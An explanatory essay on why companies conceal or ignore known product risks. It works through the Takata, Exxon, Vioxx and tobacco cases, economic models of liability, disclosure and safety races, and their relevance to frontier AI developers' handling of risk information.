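# Why companies ignore or suppress known risks, from tobacco to frontier AI

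## What it means for a firm to ignore or suppress a known risk

From about 2000, the Japanese car-parts supplier Takata knew that some of its airbag inflators had ruptured in testing, and it sent carmakers falsified reports that left ruptures out. Its executives kept withholding the true data after inflators had begun to injure and kill people on the road. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*.

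Takata's conduct is the plainest form of a wider pattern, in which a firm knows, or has good reason to know, that a profitable product is dangerous, and hides the danger, disputes it or avoids finding out. A risk is foreseeable if a competent firm could have anticipated the harm from what people knew at the time. Suppression means hiding, delaying, distorting or discrediting evidence of a risk that the firm holds or could obtain. Ignoring a risk is broader and also includes having the evidence and doing nothing with it. Many products hurt people even though the firm neither ignored nor suppressed a known risk, and these cases can look much the same from outside, so we need to separate them first.

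### Four situations that people run together

The first is concealment. Takata is a clear case because its employees, including key executives, routinely discussed the falsified test results by email, and the company later admitted it. To show concealment, an investigator needs a dated record that the decision-makers had the result, and evidence that they gave outsiders a different one. Prosecutors also charged three Takata executives individually, but those charges were allegations, and the company's admissions do not establish what any of the three did.

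A firm can also publicly dispute a danger it knows about while leaving much of the science publicly available. The tobacco companies' long campaign over smoking and cancer is the famous example, and the oil company Exxon is a more contested one. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83% of the projections proved accurate, and their average, 0.20°C of warming per decade, agreed with those of academic and government scientists. In public, the company overemphasised the uncertainties and disparaged climate models.

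Exxon rejects the charge. In Scientific American's report on the study, company spokesperson Todd Spitler replied that Exxon's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and pointed to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed and available to the public. That is a fair answer to an accusation of secrecy, because five of the twelve documents containing projections were journal papers. It does not answer the accusation that Exxon's public statements contradicted the papers. Testing that accusation requires comparing what the firm's experts wrote with what the firm told the public in the same years.

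Other firms practice strategic ignorance, which means they avoid finding out about a harm so that they won't have to act on it. Wagner (2004) traced the incentive to existing laws, which did not require firms to assess the harm they might do and could subject those that did to extra regulation. Strategic ignorance is very hard to prove because the study that would provide the best evidence was never done. Experimenters can stage the choice in a laboratory, where they know exactly what each participant could have found out. In a real company, investigators look for traces of the decision, such as a proposed test that managers turned down or a lawyer's advice against running one. Without such a trace, a missing study may mean only that nobody thought of it.

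Some firms are honestly mistaken about a risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, recounts how a machine learning model was used to allocate care to high-risk patients. The model used each patient's health-care costs to estimate how ill the patient was. Its developers worried explicitly about bias but didn't notice that relying on costs concealed it. A group that gets less care for the same illness costs less and therefore looks healthier.

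Sometimes nobody could have been sure that a product was dangerous. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (2026), about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms that the trials before approval did not detect. After approval, regulators rely on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions, but those reports miss an estimated 90% or more of the serious ones. A firm that missed a harm this way can usually show that its staff looked for the dangers they could think of. Its response after learning of the harm is often even better evidence of whether it ignored or suppressed a known risk.

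These categories describe a company's conduct at a given moment, and a company can move from one to another as a product ages. People within the company can also be in different positions at the same time. For example, a toxicologist may know something that the head of sales has never asked about.

### The economic and legal terms

An externality is a cost of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm. The textbook case is factory smoke that sickens the neighbours but doesn't appear as an expense in the factory's accounts. Liability law is one way to make the factory pay for that harm. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) summarises the theory that a firm that must compensate the people it injures will bear the full social cost of what it does, and so will spend neither too much nor too little on safety.

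Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the visible harm, weakens that mechanism. The American drug company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug over heart attacks and strokes. According to Merck's account, reported in the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry publication, the excess found in the APPROVe trial did not begin to appear until after 18 months of continuous use. That delay is short compared with those that last decades, when the managers who made the decision may have retired before the first claim arrives.

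When someone does sue a company, each side must hand over relevant internal documents in a stage called discovery. Much of what outsiders know about what companies privately knew comes from discovery.

Under the rule of negligence, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. The usual test for a breach is a cost-benefit comparison that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury without it and L the size of the loss. The defendant is liable if

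B < P × L

Suppose a city could prevent floods at a bridge by paying an operator $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10%. A court must estimate that chance from what the city knew or should have known beforehand.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. This matters for strategic ignorance because a firm sued for negligence can plead that it did not know of the risk and had no reason to know, but it cannot use that defense under a fully strict rule. Under either rule, the injured person must still prove causation, which takes scientific research, and a stricter rule would not by itself produce the missing studies. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that corporations have postponed or reduced their liability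 by controlling this research.

### Hindsight

The bridge example comes from an experiment in which Kamin and Rachlinski played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group heard a city planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire a bridge operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, in which the city had chosen not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city was liable. Both groups used the same 10% threshold for flood risk. In the planning hearing, 6 of 25 participants (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable.

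The judge also warned some of the trial participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made no detectable difference. Of the participants who were warned, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who were not.

Students judging alone may decide differently from a jury, and a trial invites blame more than a planning meeting does. Still, Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment with professional judges that had a similar result. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors that can produce such results. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, while outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident must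 have been careless.

The people judging in advance may still have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that there may also be a "foresight bias," in which people underestimate whatever has not happened yet.

When studying companies, it is better to use evidence that would look the same if the harm had never happened. Exxon's projections of global warming came true, but that is weak evidence of what a manager in 1982 ought to have believed. It is stronger evidence that the projections agreed with independent science and that a 1982 briefing containing one of them circulated widely among Exxon's management, because both facts would hold even if the world had not warmed.

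### Four ways to manage information about a risk

Evidence that a firm knew about a risk doesn't show what it did with that knowledge. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort harmful practices into four types. Firms can influence what research gets done and how (information generation), control who sees it (visibility), shape how much people trust it (perceived credibility), and avoid or limit recognition of the risk (acknowledgment). The Vioxx case can illustrate all four.

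Generation comes first because the other three depend on it. In 2000 a Merck-funded trial called VIGOR found more heart trouble among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does, and Merck largely controlled whether that explanation was tested. The Pink Sheet reported that when the Merck scientist Alise Reicin was later asked why the company had not gathered more data on it, she replied that some laboratory testing had supported the theory, but that the most important question was whether Vioxx itself carried a risk. Merck had by then added a cardiovascular safety measure to APPROVe, a trial already under way, whose results ended the drug's sales. The example therefore shows the power a sponsor has over research but doesn't prove that Merck abused it.

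Merck's delay in disclosing evidence of risk is harder to explain as scientific doubt. In April 2001 the company's own pooled analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's disease showed a significant increase in deaths among patients on the drug. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that relies on litigation documents, reports that Merck did not promptly disclose this to the US Food and Drug Administration or promptly publish it. The two published papers described the drug as "well tolerated".

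The paper on another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, gained credibility from its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, an outside academic whose name doctors would have seen at the top. It left out the deaths of some participants. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, recounts how Lisse later explained that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft before asking for help with the paper.

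California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* describes an email in which Edward Scolnick, a senior Merck scientist, wanted more data to make clear that the problem affected the whole class of drugs, not only Vioxx. A month later, a company news release confirmed the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". Merck also gave its salespeople a pamphlet meant to ease doctors' concerns about the VIGOR trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*.

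In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) wrote for Merck that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false" and that the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate. The letter responds to a critic of drug advertising and does not address the April 2001 analysis. Based on these sources, the naproxen theory looks like a real scientific position that also happened to suit the company, but the delay over the deaths looks much worse.

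### Why the question arises for AI developers

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China. Ezell and Bucknall wrote their classification with such firms in mind, because the developers often control how information about their models' risks is produced and shared. So a regulator or an insurer may have to judge a developer on evidence the developer supplied.

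Grey and Segerie (2025) add the economic half of the argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Competition might lead a developer to release a system it knows is dangerous, since the developer keeps the gains while others bear much of the harm. They base this on an analogy with older industries, which is a reason to investigate but not evidence that any particular company has done it.

The analogy with tobacco has an obvious weakness because AI executives, unlike cigarette makers, have said publicly that their product might kill everyone. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* notes that tobacco executives called for more research, while AI executives talk about existential risk, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future. AlgorithmWatch regards this talk as a strategy in its own right. Many developers have also published safety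 frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks.

A company can be open about one risk and silent about another. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined which AI risks the world's 100 largest companies acknowledge. Of the 18 in the information sector, 72% acknowledged discrimination and 44% acknowledged false information, although experts rated the sector's vulnerability to both as extreme. The sector is much broader than frontier AI developers, and a company's silence about a risk does not show whether its staff know about it.

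AI developers can have better reasons for secrecy than airbag manufacturers had. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a laboratory should sometimes withhold safety research, for instance when the results would also help someone do harm, but better ways are needed to distinguish such cases from "unjustified hoarding". An outsider who knows only that a developer has not published a result cannot yet tell whether withholding it was justified.

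### The evidence and its weak points

Economists can use theory to work out when concealing a risk would be profitable under certain assumptions, but theory cannot show that anyone concealed one. Internal documents are the best evidence of what people knew, but lawyers and journalists pick out the damaging ones, and one worried scientist does not speak for a company. Researchers may also favor one side. Two of the three who studied Exxon's projections disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies.

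Natural experiments compare places or firms that differ by accident rather than by random assignment, and they mislead if those places or firms also differ in some other way that matters. Laboratory experiments assign people at random, but usually with small stakes and a pretend job. Surveys depend on what managers will admit. Statistical comparisons, such as those between industry-funded and independent studies, can establish a pattern across hundreds of cases without showing the motive. Trial records contain sworn, cross-examined testimony, but most lawsuits end in settlements, which don't prove intent.

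Researchers mostly study firms that were caught. The record leaves out firms that successfully concealed a risk and firms that found a hazard early and quietly fixed it, so the notorious cases cannot be used to estimate how often firms ignore or suppress known risks.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a way to estimate the hidden part for one kind of misconduct. Write F for a firm committing fraud. Then

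Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) / Pr(caught, given F)

Estimating how common fraud is requires dividing the rate of exposed frauds by the chance of detection, which is normally unknown. But in late 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the Enron scandal, and its former clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, came under intense scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short sellers. Dyck and colleagues assumed that these clients had been no more dishonest than other firms, which earlier accounting research supports, and looked only at frauds that had begun before the collapse. Any extra exposures among the former clients must then come from the extra scrutiny. As a hypothetical example, if frauds were exposed at 1 in 100 ordinary firms and 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, since even the intense scrutiny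 will have missed some.

Their best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. Different measures of misconduct gave figures from 29 to 52%. They concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Strictly, this is alleged fraud, since the cases settled before any court ruled on intent.

The one-third figure is for securities fraud, which means misleading investors, so it isn't a reliable guide to how often hidden product hazards are detected. Detection could be better for product hazards, because injured people complain. But it could easily be worse when the harm takes years to appear, because until then there may be no visible injury to complain about.

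## Economic theory: when concealing a hazard pays

A harm that takes decades to appear is hard to detect and cheap for the firm that causes it. A payment due in twenty years costs much less than the same payment today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. A firm that earns 7% a year needs to set aside only about $26 now for every $100 it will owe in twenty years. Economists call the 7% a discount rate and the $26 a present value.

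### The firm's calculation

Suppose a company discovers that one of its products is dangerous. It can withdraw the product, or say nothing and carry on selling it. If it cares only about money, carrying on pays when

present value of profit > p × F / (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability that a court eventually holds the firm liable, F is the penalty, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years before the firm pays.

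Suppose a product earns a company $100 million a year for ten years and causes $2 billion of harm. The company has a 30% chance of being held liable, in which case it would pay a penalty equal to the harm after twenty years. At a 7% discount rate, the profit is worth about $702 million today and the expected penalty about $155 million, so the company gains roughly $547 million by continuing to sell the product. Withdrawing it would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded about $9.1 billion.

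In this example, either the delay or the uncertainty alone would make concealment profitable. If the company were certain to pay the full $2 billion in twenty years, the present value of that cost would be $517 million. If it had a 30% chance of having to pay immediately, the expected cost would be $600 million. Both amounts are less than the profit.

Whether the company's choice is bad for society depends partly on how much we discount injuries that happen twenty years from now. Someone who discounted them at 7% would value them at $517 million, as the company does, and might conclude that the product was worth selling. At discount rates below about 5%, the harm outweighs the profit.

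Concealment can lower the chance of liability (p) and lengthen the time before the company has to pay (t). Halving the chance of liability would save this company about $78 million in today's money, and delaying the payment by another five years would save about $45 million. The company could therefore spend tens of millions of dollars disputing the science and still gain. These numbers are invented, but the chemical company DuPont faced this kind of choice over PFOA, which it used to make Teflon.

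### Detection and punishment

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover white-collar crime and tax evasion as well as robbery, and it applies equally well to a firm weighing the risk of a lawsuit.

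A risk-neutral offender, one who cares only about the average result, responds to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Becker noticed that because police and courts are expensive, a government facing such offenders could save money by catching almost none of them and punishing those few very harshly. A $9.1 billion penalty for a $2 billion harm is a mild version of this policy.

Judges have tended to think that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker showed that this would be true of offenders who like risk, and cited research on seven serious crimes in the United States showing that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those crimes included murder and burglary, so the finding may not carry over to companies. Data on companies could settle the question, since if firms are risk-neutral, a 10% rise in the chance of getting caught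 should reduce violations about as much as a 10% rise in the fine.

### When the firm cannot pay

A large penalty deters a firm only if the firm can pay it. Suppose our company will have $1 billion left when the judgment arrives. Its expected penalty is then worth $78 million today, whether the court awards $2 billion or $9.1 billion. Even if the company were certain to be held liable, the penalty would cost it only $258 million in today's terms, so no combination of detection and damages would deter it. The company can also reduce the amount it could lose by paying out its profits to shareholders during the twenty years before the judgment.

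Liability deters a firm less when the damages it might owe exceed what it could ever pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat that liability exactly like one of $30,000. The same reasoning applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets whose nuclear plant could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build a plant that it shouldn't build, and may then spend too little on safety.

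In Shavell's model, x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead.

The problem is less severe under negligence. A $40 million precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 2% would prevent $80 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the firm's expected payment by 8% of its assets, so the firm will buy it only if those assets are at least $500 million. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution escapes liability, which lowers its expected payment by 10% of its assets, so $400 million in assets is enough.

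Strict liability gives a firm that is short of money less reason to be careful than negligence does, which complicates the case for using it to cure strategic ignorance. But Shavell assumes that courts can tell whether the firm took proper care, and this is difficult when the firm conceals its test results.

If Shavell is right, we would expect firms to take less care as their assets shrink relative to the harm they could do, and to gain by moving hazardous work into poorly funded subsidiaries. One way to test this is to study how firms respond when parent companies become more or less liable for harm their subsidiaries cause.

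### Managers with shorter horizons than their firms

In the original example, a manager who leaves after five years sees profit worth about $410 million and none of the penalty. If the company were very rich and the penalty were $20 billion, worth about $1.55 billion today, the company would lose by concealing the hazard. But a manager whose pay depends on yearly profit would have the same incentive to conceal it as before.

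Paying managers in shares doesn't solve this when investors don't know about the hazard. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even people who hold a stock briefly can gain from a long-term investment, because they can sell at a higher price before the investment pays off. By the same logic, a future liability that investors know about should lower the share price now.

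*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows that share ownership can even make things worse. In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up something worth more later, and investors can't see how much was given up. Investors use earnings to forecast the firm's future, so higher earnings raise the share price. Investors also know that managers inflate earnings, and they discount the reported figures accordingly. But a manager who stopped inflating earnings would face the same discount, so managers keep inflating them. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

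The model has a formula for the lowest return at which managers will make an investment that outsiders can't see:

minimum return = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r] − 1

Here π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell each period, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. If managers never sell, the minimum return is r, as it should be. If r is 7% and π and α are both 10%, the minimum return is about 36%.

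Stein's examples of hidden investments are client service and low introductory prices, but safety research also fits when investors can't separate its cost from general operating expenses. The pressure to raise current earnings should be weaker at start-ups, because their current earnings reveal little about their future. One money manager told Stein that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. But start-ups often need to sell new shares, which raises π and so strengthens the pressure.

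The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought that stock market pressure disciplined managers who would otherwise waste money, and that short-termism arose mainly when managers held too little stock. Share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, which seems to support Jensen. Stein replied that this is weak evidence, because a short-sighted manager would only approve a very good project.

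Stein's model implies that managers about to sell shares will cut hidden spending more than visible spending. This is hard to check because the spending they are most likely to cut is also the hardest to find in company accounts. Surveys and workplace injury records may reveal more.

### Why a firm might disclose anyway

The analysis so far has assumed that outsiders draw no conclusions from a firm's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that they should. Suppose a seller has a box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". The seller therefore does best by announcing the true number.

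Economists call this unravelling. If firms have safety scores instead of apples, the safest firm publishes its score to set itself apart. Buyers then know that a silent firm is not the safest, so the next safest publishes too, and this continues until only the most dangerous firm has any reason to keep quiet. The argument doesn't rely on reputation, because Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

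Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer has time for only a few pieces, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A company that publishes its five best studies out of twenty does much the same, though doctors and customers may be less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer.

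The unravelling argument holds only if the seller's claims are truthful and easy to check, and buyers know that the seller has the information. For hazards, the last condition fails most often. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but did not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Dye's explanation is that investors can't be sure whether a silent manager has any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests sometimes come back inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, which buyers can't distinguish from inconclusive ones.

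In a simple example, a safe product is worth $100 to buyers, a dangerous one is worth nothing, and half of all products are dangerous. If half of firms have tested their product, and only those with good results disclose them, then two-thirds of the silent firms haven't tested. Buyers will pay about $33 for a silent firm's product. A firm that knows its product is dangerous therefore gets $33 by saying nothing, while an honest firm that hasn't tested gets $33 for something worth $50 on average. If 90% of firms have tested, the price of a silent firm's product falls to about $9.

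In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye derived the testable prediction that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. By this reasoning, a public record that a test took place would reduce withholding even if it didn't include the result.

### Why a firm might not test

A company can also avoid having anything to disclose by not testing its product. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the earlier product, which earns $702 million in present value, is dangerous, and the penalty is now $10 billion. If the company knows of the danger and keeps selling, its chance of liability is 30% and the expected penalty has a present value of $775 million, so it would stop. If it never tested, it can plead that it had no reason to know, and its chance of liability for a dangerous product falls to 10%.

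Without a test, the company expects to make about $573 million after allowing for the penalty. With a test, it has a 50% chance of keeping the $702 million and a 50% chance of having to withdraw the product, for an average of $351 million. The company therefore expects to make $222 million more by not testing, even if the test is free.

If the company faced the same 30% chance of liability whether or not it had tested, selling without a test would be worth about $315 million, and testing would be the better choice. A legal rule that punishes knowledge can therefore discourage the company from acquiring it, even though it deters a company that already knows. In practice, strict liability would not make the two probabilities equal, because causation would still be harder to prove without the study. Firms are therefore likely to test less where a bad result would do them more legal damage, and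 more where the law requires the test.

### Racing against competitors

A firm may also cut safety to keep a rival from getting ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for AI, with n teams competing to build the first powerful system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

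A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety a little is slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time.

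Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Setting μ = 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

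More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

Surprisingly, the outcome in the model is always safest when no one knows how capable the teams are. This gives no reason to keep hazards secret, since nobody in the model conceals a hazard and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

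This also makes the model a poor description of tobacco or leaded petrol. Those companies could leave much of the harm to other people, whereas a team in the race suffers as much as anyone from a disaster it causes, yet still cuts safety. The model's other assumptions are also severe (there is one prize, safety always slows a team down, and there are no customers, courts or regulators), so the numbers in the table should not be read as forecasts.

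When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If this holds for AI developers, they will test more thoroughly when they are far ahead than when a rival is close behind. That prediction could still be checked against release dates and testing records.

### When candour pays

Many companies do test their products and withdraw the bad ones, and economists have good explanations for this too. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines reputations and brand names as reasons to keep promises that no court enforces. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the mechanism: sellers maintain high quality to keep the profits they expect from future prices above their costs.

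Suppose customers' trust is worth an extra $100 million a year to our company, across all its products and indefinitely. That is worth about $1.43 billion today. If customers were certain to discover the hazard after one year and never trusted the company again, concealment would cost it about $1.34 billion in lost trust, and it would do far better to disclose. If discovery takes twenty years and is only 30% likely, the expected loss is about $111 million, and concealment pays even after adding the $155 million penalty. Reputation is a strong deterrent when customers find out quickly, but a long delay before discovery weakens it, as it weakens the deterrent effect of the courts.

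Insurers could in principle bring the distant penalty forward by charging firms for it every year. Shavell found that this works if insurers can observe how careful a firm is. If they can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance can leave the public less safe than no insurance. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Firms that can't fully pay for the harm they might do also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. For someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear.

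*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but only if governments impose a carefully designed mandate. Part of that argument depends on whether AI developers could pay for the harm they might cause.

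Long-term owners help with a narrower problem, the neglect of a company's own distant gains and losses. In Stein's model, managers who never sell their shares make every worthwhile investment. Similarly, an owner who will still hold the company in twenty years has reason to care about a $20 billion penalty. But that owner would still gain from concealment in the original example, where the company keeps $702 million and expects to pay $155 million, because other people bear the remaining costs.

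Trout argues that markets discipline firms better when a product hurts its customers than when it hurts outsiders, since customers can buy elsewhere. If so, companies will probably be more open about defects that customers soon notice than about slow harms to outsiders.

Something similar may apply to what AI companies choose to study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, a field whose best-known technique also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass the companies. None was specifically about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, where the commercial benefit is less obvious. The companies may have done research they didn't publish,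 and the count is now more than two years old.

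## Internal documents: what the tobacco companies knew

Theory can show when hiding a hazard would be profitable, but we need a company's internal documents to see whether its managers thought that way. American cigarette makers eventually had to disclose about 40 million pages of them. In one from 1978, a Philip Morris executive wrote that admitting the harm of heavy smoking could lead to lawsuits "in which the industry would have no defence". The executive was worried about p, the previous section's term for the chance that a court holds the firm liable.

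### The cancer studies and the Plaza Hotel meeting

In 1950, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill interviewed patients in twenty London-area hospitals and found that those with lung cancer were more likely to be heavy smokers than those with other diseases. The same year, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar link in a study of 684 people with lung cancer. Interviews like these can't rule out every other cause, and many people had blamed the rise in lung cancer on cars, roads and factories. But in 1953 Wynder reported that tobacco tar caused cancer when painted on the skin of mice. By then Reader's Digest had described the research to the public in an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and both cigarette sales and tobacco share prices had dipped.

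In 1953, scientists did not yet agree that smoking caused lung cancer, so an honest tobacco executive could still have had doubts. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler dated the consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

In December of that year, the heads of the leading companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, and they jointly hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeal from Kessler's decision, describes the firm's planning memo. The companies had agreed not to seek an advantage by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky, or by claiming that a filter or a longer butt made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

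This agreement blocked the unravelling Grossman described, in which the safest seller speaks up first and buyers then become suspicious of sellers who stay silent. It did not last, since the companies later sold low-tar brands as less harmful. The memo is good evidence of coordination and shows that everyone present knew what smokers feared, but it is weaker evidence that the executives themselves believed cigarettes caused cancer.

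### The Frank Statement and the selling of doubt

On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. It told smokers that there was no proof cigarettes caused lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that the companies believed their products were not injurious to health. The companies also promised to fund research and cooperate closely with public health officials. They kept calling the matter an open question for more than forty years.

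The research money went through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill & Knowlton's president, John Hill, had persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The committee hired an accomplished scientist, C.C. Little, to lead its work. Much of the research it funded was basic research in fields such as immunology and genetics, where even good work might do little to settle whether cigarettes caused cancer. The council and the industry's lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, also funded "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

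An internal industry memo from 1969 states that "Doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. A vice-president of the Tobacco Institute described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Historians now call this manufacturing doubt. A company doing it only has to keep the scientific argument going, not win it, and a careful writer can do that without writing anything plainly false. This careful wording later became part of the companies' legal defence.

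### Operation Berkshire

In 1976, Tony Garrett, the chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, wrote confidentially to the president of Philip Morris International to propose a joint defence, code-named Operation Berkshire. In June 1977, the heads of seven of the world's largest tobacco companies met secretly at Shockerwick House, an English country house, to avoid "being picked off one by one". They agreed not to concede that smoking damages health, and to sue if governments passed laws forcing certain concessions on them.

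Francey and Chapman's *Operation Berkshire* (2000) reconstructs the companies' plan from industry papers that had by then appeared on the internet. The companies ran it through the International Committee on Smoking Issues, later called INFOTAB, which worked with manufacturers' associations in many countries. The group gathered intelligence on anti-smoking campaigners, looked for allies and commissioned research helpful to the industry. In the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), a committee of experts concluded that companies had deliberately tried for years to subvert the organisation's work on smoking.

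The pact made sense because an admission by one company would have been evidence against the others. Documents are unusually good evidence of coordination because rivals who want to act together have to write to each other or meet. The letters and the meeting would be hard to explain if the seven firms had simply reached the same scientific view independently.

### What they said in private and in public

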